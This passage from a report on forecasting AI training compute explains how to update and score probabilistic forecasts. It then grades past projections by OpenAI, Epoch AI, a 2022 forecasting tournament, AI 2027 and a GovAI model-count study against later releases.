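If news changes a number in the formula, the forecaster should recalculate. If Epoch AI raised its estimate for Astra to 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, for example, the multiple needed for 10^28 would fall from 10 to 7.7, and the trend forecast for December would rise from 7 to 11 per cent.

Other news is evidence about something outsiders can't see, such as a run in progress. This kind of news is easier to handle with odds, the chance of a "yes" divided by the chance of a "no". The forecaster estimates how many times more likely the news would be if the answer will be "yes" than if it will be "no", and multiplies the odds by that number. For example, a forecast of 8 per cent has odds of 0.087. If the news is four times more likely in the "yes" case, the odds become 0.35, which converts back to a probability of 26 per cent (0.35 divided by 1.35). The multipliers in the table are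 illustrative.

| News about the 10^28 question | Multiply the odds by | Forecast moves from 8% to |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI confirms by January 2027 that one run is using about 400,000 GPUs | 4 | 26% |
| SpaceXAI gives most of Colossus 2 to one run by May 2027 | 2.5 | 18% |
| An unconfirmed rumour of a giant run | 1.1 | 9% |
| A developer announces a site that will open in 2028 | 1 | 8% |
| One developer delays training by six weeks | 0.9 | 7% |
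| OpenAI rules out a very large run in 2027 | 0.5 | 4% |

The candidate table can be used to check these multipliers. OpenAI accounts for almost half of the table's total, so ruling it out should roughly halve the forecast.

News about disclosure should change the forecast only slightly. Thezvi reports that in November OpenAI published how the perplexity of its base models had improved over time and called on other developers to do the same. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so a sudden improvement could alert outsiders to a much larger run, although better algorithms also lower perplexity. If this raised the chance that a compute figure becomes public from 90 to 95 per cent, the forecast for 10^28 would rise by less than half a percentage point.

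The absence of news matters more and is easy to overlook. If nobody has passed Astra by 1 July 2027, the question becomes whether compute will rise tenfold in six months, and the same weights and factors give a probability of less than 2 per cent. If a developer has published a model of 3 × 10^27 FLOP by 1 June, the forecast is about 15 per cent. A forecaster who repeats the calculation on the first of every month will catch the gradual decline in probability and rarely need a large correction at the end.

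## Scoring forecasts against later releases

If a forecaster gives an 85 per cent chance that a model trained with 10^27 FLOP will be released by May 2027, no single outcome can prove her wrong, because she also gave a 15 per cent chance that it won't be. Scoring rules therefore compare each probability with what happened and average the scores over many questions. Forecasts of training compute are harder to score than most, because the outcomes are themselves estimates and there are very few of them.

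### Grading a probability

The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". Lower is better. For a forecast of 85 per cent:

- If the answer is "yes", the score is (0.85 − 1)² = 0.02.
- If the answer is "no", the score is (0.85 − 0)² = 0.72.

The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. It is never above zero, and closer to zero is better. For the same forecast:

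- If the answer is "yes", the score is ln 0.85 = −0.16.
- If the answer is "no", the score is ln 0.15 = −1.90.

Both are proper scoring rules, so a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating what she believes. If she believes the probability is q but states p, her expected Brier score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p². Its slope with respect to p is 2(p − q), so the score is lowest when p equals q. The absolute difference between probability and outcome is not a proper scoring rule, because someone who believed 60 per cent would do best to say 100.

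The Brier and logarithmic scores differ most in how they treat confident mistakes. Suppose one forecaster gives an 8 per cent chance that a model trained with 10^28 FLOP will be released by the end of 2027, another gives 1 per cent, and the model is released by then. Their Brier scores are nearly the same, at 0.85 and 0.98, but their logarithmic scores are −2.53 and −4.61. The logarithmic score is therefore better at separating forecasters on rare jumps in compute. However, a forecaster who gives zero probability to something that then happens scores minus infinity, and their average stays at minus infinity however good their later forecasts are.

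Scores are comparable only between forecasts made on the same question at about the same time. The RAND question became much easier as the record rose, so anyone who joined late had an advantage.

### Grading a number

The natural measure of error for a forecast of size is orders of magnitude, log10(forecast / outcome). A forecast twice the true figure has an error of +0.30, and one half the true figure has an error of −0.30. As percentages, these errors would be 100 per cent and 50 per cent, although both forecasts are off by a factor of two.

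If the forecaster also gives ranges, an analyst can check their coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside them. About nine in ten outcomes should fall inside 90 per cent intervals. With only three intervals, though, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster has a 27 per cent chance of at least one miss.

Scoring by coverage alone also rewards ranges too wide to be useful. The interval score corrects this by adding the width of the range to a penalty for missing. For a 90 per cent interval, the penalty is 20 times the distance by which the outcome falls outside the range. Lower scores are better. If the outcome is 2 × 10^27 FLOP, a range of 10^26 to 10^27 is one order of magnitude wide and misses by 0.30 orders of magnitude, so it scores 7.0. A range of 10^25 to 10^28 contains the outcome and scores 3.0, while a range of 10^27 to 3 × 10^27 also contains it and scores about 0.5.

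### When to score

A compute estimate may come out weeks after a model's release and change months later, as Epoch AI's estimates for GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 did. The simplest solution is to score forecasts twice, once on the date set in the question's rules and again a year later with the revised figures. The first score determines the winner, while the second is a better measure of how well each forecaster understood what was happening.

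Small differences in forecast error mean little when the model's actual training compute is uncertain. Epoch AI's estimates from benchmark scores are off by a factor of 2.2 on average, or 0.34 orders of magnitude. If two forecasts differ from such an estimate by 0.1 and 0.3 orders of magnitude, the estimate is too imprecise to show which forecast was more accurate.

For a yes-or-no question, an analyst can weight the two possible scores by the chance that each answer is correct. Suppose one person gave 80 per cent to Astra passing 10^27 FLOP and another gave 30 per cent. Epoch AI's figure makes the answer "no", so their Brier scores are 0.64 and 0.09. But even if that figure is rated "confident", there is a 46 per cent chance that the true total is above the line. Weighting by that chance changes the scores to 0.36 and 0.27, which cuts the second person's lead from 0.55 to 0.09.

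### Size and date

A forecast that the training compute record will reach a certain size by a certain date can miss by very different amounts on size and date, so scoring it only as "wrong" can hide how close it came on one of them. In 2024, Epoch AI projected that the largest models would pass 10^26 FLOP that year if training compute kept growing fourfold annually. At the end of the year, the record was still Gemini Ultra's 5 × 10^25 FLOP, so the forecast was too high by a factor of two. Grok 3 passed the threshold on 17 February 2025, which made the forecast date wrong by only seven weeks.

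Under the same projection, the largest model would use more than 1,000 times the training compute of a 10^24 FLOP model "by 2026". The ratio was 500 at the start of 2026, and Astra later raised it to 940. It fell short of 1,000 by a factor of two if "by 2026" means by the start of the year, or by 6 per cent if it includes releases during the year.

The error in a forecast date can't be measured exactly until the event happens. If the predicted date has passed, an analyst can say only that the forecast is off by at least the time elapsed since then. Leaving such cases out of the average would make forecasters look more accurate than they are.

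### OpenAI's 2018 trend

OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling time described growth from 2012 to May 2018, but many people used it to think about the future. Over the two years to GPT-3's release in May 2020, it implies seven doublings, or about 130x growth.

The size of the error depends on where the trend line starts. OpenAI's chart put AlphaGo Zero at more than 10^23 FLOP. Extending the trend from that level in May 2018 gives at least 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP by May 2020. GPT-3 used 3.1 × 10^23, so this is more than 40 times too high, an error of at least +1.6 orders of magnitude. But Epoch AI's later data put AlphaGo Zero well below Google's translation system GNMT, which used roughly 7 × 10^21 FLOP. Starting from GNMT's level instead gives about 9 × 10^23 FLOP, an error of +0.4.

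That difference disappears if the line starts at GPT-3, whose compute is well established. Another 22 doublings from there would have brought the record to 1.4 × 10^30 FLOP by September 2026, about 1,500 times Epoch AI's figure for Astra. The pace therefore did not last, however the first two years are graded.

### Epoch AI's lines from GPT-3

In a May 2024 study, Epoch AI tested its own growth rates by projecting compute forward from GPT-3 (3 × 10^23 FLOP) at 4x and 5x a year. The table extends these projections to the later record training runs. A plus sign means the projection was too high.

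| Model | Release | Estimate (FLOP) | Line at 4x | Error | Line at 5x | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 1.4 × 10^25 | −0.16 | 2.7 × 10^25 | +0.11 |
| Gemini Ultra | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10^25 | 4.0 × 10^25 | −0.10 | 8.7 × 10^25 | +0.24 |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10^26 | 2.1 × 10^26 | −0.22 | 6.0 × 10^26 | +0.24 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 3.6 × 10^26 | −0.14 | 1.1 × 10^27 | +0.35 |
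| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 9.4 × 10^26 | 1.8 × 10^27 | +0.28 | 7.2 × 10^27 | +0.89 |

GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra were already out and helped to determine the growth rates of the lines, so the first two rows are not forecasts. Epoch AI also checked what a forecaster could have predicted with data from before GPT-3. In those data, training compute grew 3.2x a year for all notable models and 6.9x a year for frontier models. Those rates imply between 1.8 × 10^25 and 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP for Gemini Ultra. The true figure lies within that range, but the range spans a factor of 15.

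The last three rows are a real test, and the 4x line did well. It was within a factor of two every time, while the record rose almost 20-fold. The 5x line was reasonable until 2025 and then much too high.

Grading forecasts only on release days makes a trend line look more accurate than it is, because the record has just risen. The day before Grok 3 came out, the 4x line stood at 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP and the record at 5 × 10^25, an error of +0.62. On release day the error was −0.22. Grading on fixed dates, such as the first of each month, avoids this bias.

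Uncertainty about Astra's training compute also affects the verdict. The hardware evidence allows a range of 5 × 10^26 to 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP, which includes the 4x line but not the 5x one. *GPT 6* guesses that training began around January 2026 and that pre-training ended around July. It gives no evidence for those dates, but a 180-day run on 100,000 GB200s at 40 per cent utilisation would have used 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP, which would make the 4x line's error only +0.06. It is therefore fair to say that growth of 5x a year failed this test, but too early to say so of 4x.

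### The 2022 forecasting tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament over four months. In the tournament, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts argued in teams and made their last updates on 31 October 2022. One question was about the largest AI experiment, measured by spending on compute in dollars rather than by FLOP. According to Hadshar, who wrote up the results with the institute, the median forecast for the end of 2024 was $35 million among superforecasters and $60 million among experts.

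Gemini Ultra, the largest published model on that date, gives a rough outcome. At 40 per cent utilisation, its 5 × 10^25 FLOP of training compute would take about 35 million H100-hours, which would cost $70 million to $140 million at an assumed rent of $2 to $4 an hour. The superforecasters' median was too low by a factor of two to four, a log10 error of −0.3 to −0.6. The experts' log10 error was −0.1 to −0.4.

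This grade is lenient because it counts only models published by the deadline. Grok 3's pre-training was over by 3 January 2025, so nearly all of it took place before the deadline. On the same assumptions, that run cost at least $490 million, which is 14 times the superforecasters' figure and eight times the experts'.

The growth forecasts look worse than the forecasts for 2024. Hadshar calculated that the superforecasters' answers for 2024 and 2050 implied spending growth of 6 to 11 per cent a year, and the experts' 6 to 20 per cent. In 2023, Epoch AI used 34 to 91 per cent, extrapolating from past data. If the largest run cost $60 million in 2023, as Epoch AI estimated, and Astra cost $500 million to $1 billion, as Infobae estimates, spending grew by roughly 95 to 140 per cent a year, above even Epoch AI's range. The tournament's rates cover a much longer period, so they could still turn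 out right on average, but only if spending soon levels off or falls.

Epoch AI's model of when AI would transform the economy gave a median year of 2036 with its usual inputs, 2065 with the superforecasters' inputs, and 2052 with the experts'. Spending growth was the biggest cause of the difference.

The experts did somewhat better than the superforecasters on this question, and they also did better on AI benchmarks. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance of AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts 8.6 per cent. AI reached that level in July 2025, giving the forecasts Brier scores of 0.95 and 0.84 and logarithmic scores of −3.8 and −2.5. Both groups did badly, and the logarithmic score penalises the superforecasters' extra confidence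 much more heavily than the Brier score does.

Across all 38 questions the institute had scored, however, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two mechanical rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but it did not clearly beat the trend rule.

### AI 2027's model of 10^27 FLOP

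*AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario of AI development that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes a fictional American company that, in late 2025, offers the public a model trained with 10^27 FLOP. The largest published model at the end of that year was Grok 4, at 5 × 10^26 FLOP, so the size error was +0.30 in log10 units. The date error is larger. According to Epoch AI's figures, no published model had clearly reached 10^27 FLOP by early December 2026, so the scenario was at least 11 months early.

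Commenters objected at the time that a site with 100,000 H100s, as large as any in use during GPT-4.5's training, delivers about 3 × 10^26 FLOP in three months. Reaching 10^27 FLOP on the same chips would take most of a year, or a switch to 8-bit numbers and more than one site. The objection was about right for that generation of models. Epoch AI now estimates that GPT-4.5 used 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP and Grok 3 used 3.5 × 10^26.

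But the same line of argument allowed for a 10^27 FLOP model soon afterwards. The first 100,000 Blackwell chips at Abilene were due by the summer of 2025, and they could perform 10^27 FLOP in about four months. According to Epoch AI's data, that capacity was in place by December 2025, and Astra came out nine months later. The arithmetic for the chips was sound, but the delay came from the months needed to install them, run the training and prepare the release, which a calculation of FLOP doesn't include.

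The scenario's self-assessment in early 2026 put measurable progress at roughly two-thirds of the pace the scenario had described. Training compute fell further behind. Grok 3 held the record when the scenario came out, and by the end of 2025 the record had risen by 0.15 orders of magnitude, about a third of the 0.46 that the scenario required.

*AI 2027* describes one possible future, so it gives no probability for the 10^27 model and can't be graded with the Brier or logarithmic score. Its authors may have thought the event only moderately likely. Anyone who wants credit for such a scenario should attach a probability or a range to each number in it.

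### How many large models there would be

Two studies from spring 2025 projected the number of models above fixed compute thresholds. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, written for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Kumar and Manning (2025) assumed that the total compute used for AI would grow about 4.1x a year, a weighted average of 6.3x from past data and 3.4x from a detailed outside analysis. They allocated 40 per cent of the total to training released models in 2025 and 2026 and 30 per cent after that, then divided this training compute among models of different sizes in the same proportions as in 2017 to 2023. The projected count depends heavily on the largest run's share of training compute. If that share is half, at most two runs can be that large, compared with 20 if it is 5 per cent.

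Epoch AI first projected that the largest training run would grow 4.6x a year, then drew the sizes of the other models from the historical spread of sizes below the largest run.

| Projection | Threshold (FLOP) | Date | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 10^26 | Start of 2026 | 10 | |
| Epoch AI | 10^26 | Start of 2027 | 30 | 10 to 80 (scenarios) |
| Epoch AI | 10^26 | Start of 2028 | 80 | |
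| Kumar and Manning | 10^26 | End of 2028 | 81 | 45 to 148 (90% interval) |
| Kumar and Manning | 10^25 | End of 2028 | 165 | 103 to 306 (90% interval) |

Epoch AI expected the number of models above 10^26 FLOP to reach about 80 one year earlier than Kumar and Manning did, so the two median forecasts can't both be right.

Only the first row's forecast date has arrived. Epoch AI's table contained three such models in September 2025, against ten projected for the start of 2026, which gives a provisional error of +0.5. Models released in the last months of 2025, or whose compute is estimated late, could reduce the error. The projection counts a base model and its post-trained versions as one, so if xAI built Grok 4 on Grok 3, the count would fall from three to two and the error would increase.

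Epoch AI had tested its method by fitting it to data up to 2022 and predicting the number of new models in 2024. The predictions were off by an average of five models across four thresholds. The forecast's error of seven models after only seven months is larger, although the test extrapolated the trend in past compute directly and left out the assumptions about investment.

Which models belong on the list is also unsettled. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list of large runs had two models above 10^26 FLOP, Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4. Only Grok 3 is among the three in the September table.

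The projections for 10^25 FLOP are more likely to hold. If developers keep adding two models a month to the mid-2025 count of 33, the total will be about 117 at the end of 2028, which is inside Kumar and Manning's interval but near the bottom. Reaching the median of 165 would require about four new models a month from now on.

Kumar and Manning also forecast how many new models each year would use at least a tenth of the largest run's compute, a measure that can't become trivial as compute grows. They expected 14 to 16, with an interval of 6 to 35. By the end of July 2025, four models released that year had a compute figure above a tenth of Grok 4's: Grok 3, GPT-4.5, Claude Opus 4 and Grok 4 itself. Several others, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, had no figure. The full-year count could still have fallen within the interval, but an analyst would have to decide how to treat models without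 figures before grading the forecast.

### What the errors have in common

The table lists one main result for each forecast, with the error in orders of magnitude.

| Forecast | Made | Claim | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's trend, extended | May 2018 | 9 × 10^23 to over 10^25 FLOP in May 2020 | 3.1 × 10^23 | +0.4 to over +1.6 |
| Epoch AI's lines, extended | May 2024 | 1.8 or 7.2 × 10^27 FLOP in September 2026 | 9.4 × 10^26 | +0.28 or +0.89 |
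| Tournament, superforecasters | October 2022 | $35 million by the end of 2024 | $70 to $140 million | −0.3 to −0.6 |
| Tournament, experts | October 2022 | $60 million by the end of 2024 | $70 to $140 million | −0.1 to −0.4 |
| *AI 2027* | April 2025 | 10^27 FLOP in late 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | +0.30 |
| Epoch AI's model count | May 2025 | 10 above 10^26 FLOP by 2026 | 3 by September 2025 | +0.5, provisional |
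| Kumar and Manning's model count | April 2025 | 81 above 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028 | Not yet due | |

The compute forecasts were too high and the spending forecasts too low, but both errors may have come from people's tendency to expect the recent pace to continue. OpenAI published its trend at the end of six years of very fast growth. *AI 2027* and both model counts appeared within four months of Grok 3, which had raised the record sevenfold. The tournament took place during a quiet period, and one team wrote that training costs seemed to have been "stuck in the $10M figure for the last few years".

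Some of the tournament's forecasters had also noticed that an older trend no longer held. One team calculated that under that trend the largest experiment would have cost $0.2 to $1.5 billion by 2021, while GPT-3 had cost only $4.6 million. They were right to reject the trend but mistakenly replaced it with almost no growth, when a slower but still rapid rate would have fitted the evidence as well.

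More recent forecasts of AI revenue were also too low. Epoch AI reports on a survey in which 421 people predicted AI progress in 2025. Their median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the outcome was $30.4 billion, an error of −0.28. The respondents expected fast progress and predicted most benchmark results well. Part of the revenue error came from an out-of-date starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the correct figure was about $6.4 billion. Even starting from $6.4 billion, the threefold growth that the more optimistic respondents assumed would have given only $19.2 billion.

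Mechanical rules do not consistently do better. From Gemini Ultra to Astra, assuming no change gives an error of −1.27, while assuming growth of 4x a year gives +0.38. From Grok 4 to Astra, the errors are −0.27 and +0.42, so assuming no change is more accurate. Because the more accurate rule depends on the period, anyone who grades a forecaster against such a rule should choose both the rule and the period before seeing the results.

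### What a handful of outcomes can't show

The errors above come from fewer independent events than the number of forecasts suggests. The slow growth after Grok 4 made both Epoch AI's trend lines and *AI 2027* less accurate, and Grok 3's release helped decide several grades. Epoch AI also supplied most of the figures for both the forecasts and the outcomes, so a shared error in its estimates would affect nearly every row. Having many forecasters doesn't add independent events, since 169 people's answers to one question about the largest run are all scored against the same outcome.

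Scores on a few questions can reveal little about a forecaster's skill. Suppose one forecaster knows that each event has a 70 per cent probability, and another always says 50 per cent. The first has a better expected Brier score, 0.21 against 0.25. Over five independent questions, however, she scores better only 53 per cent of the time. They tie 31 per cent of the time, and the second forecaster scores better in the remaining 16 per cent.

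The difference in average scores would reach twice its standard error after about 84 questions. With one independent question about the record every six months, that would take 42 years. The tournament's 38 scored questions were also not enough to show a significant difference between superforecasters and experts.

Forecasters can get feedback sooner by predicting the steps that lead to a record run. Someone who expects a 10^28 FLOP model in 2027 can predict when a developer will have 400,000 chips working at one site, when the run will start, how long it will last and how many days will pass before release. These steps are not fully independent, and developers will keep some of them secret. But they provide several outcomes to score for each model and show where a forecast went wrong. Scoring *AI 2027* this way would have separated its arithmetic about chips, which was sound, from the time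 needed to turn those chips into a published model.
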